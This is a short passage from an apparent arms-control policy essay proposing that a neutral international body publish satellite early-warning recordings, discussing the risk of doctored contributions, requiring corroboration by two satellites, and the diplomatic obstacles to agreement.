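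A rival could also poison the published recordings by contributing doctored examples. The neutral body could reduce this risk by accepting only events that at least two independently owned satellites had recorded. Even then, the collection would contain no examples of a real crisis or deliberate deception.

The legal obstacles should be smaller than they were in Moscow, because the neutral body could be an existing international organisation and neither state would have to build anything on the other's territory. The scientists who designed the test-ban network also began with joint tests, but their governments had to let them take part. Russia's answer to the call for launch notices suggests that it would be hard to get agreement on even a small new arrangement in 2026.

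Even a state that cheated on the annual test could use the published recordings to train its detector to recognise sunlit clouds and falling rocket stages.
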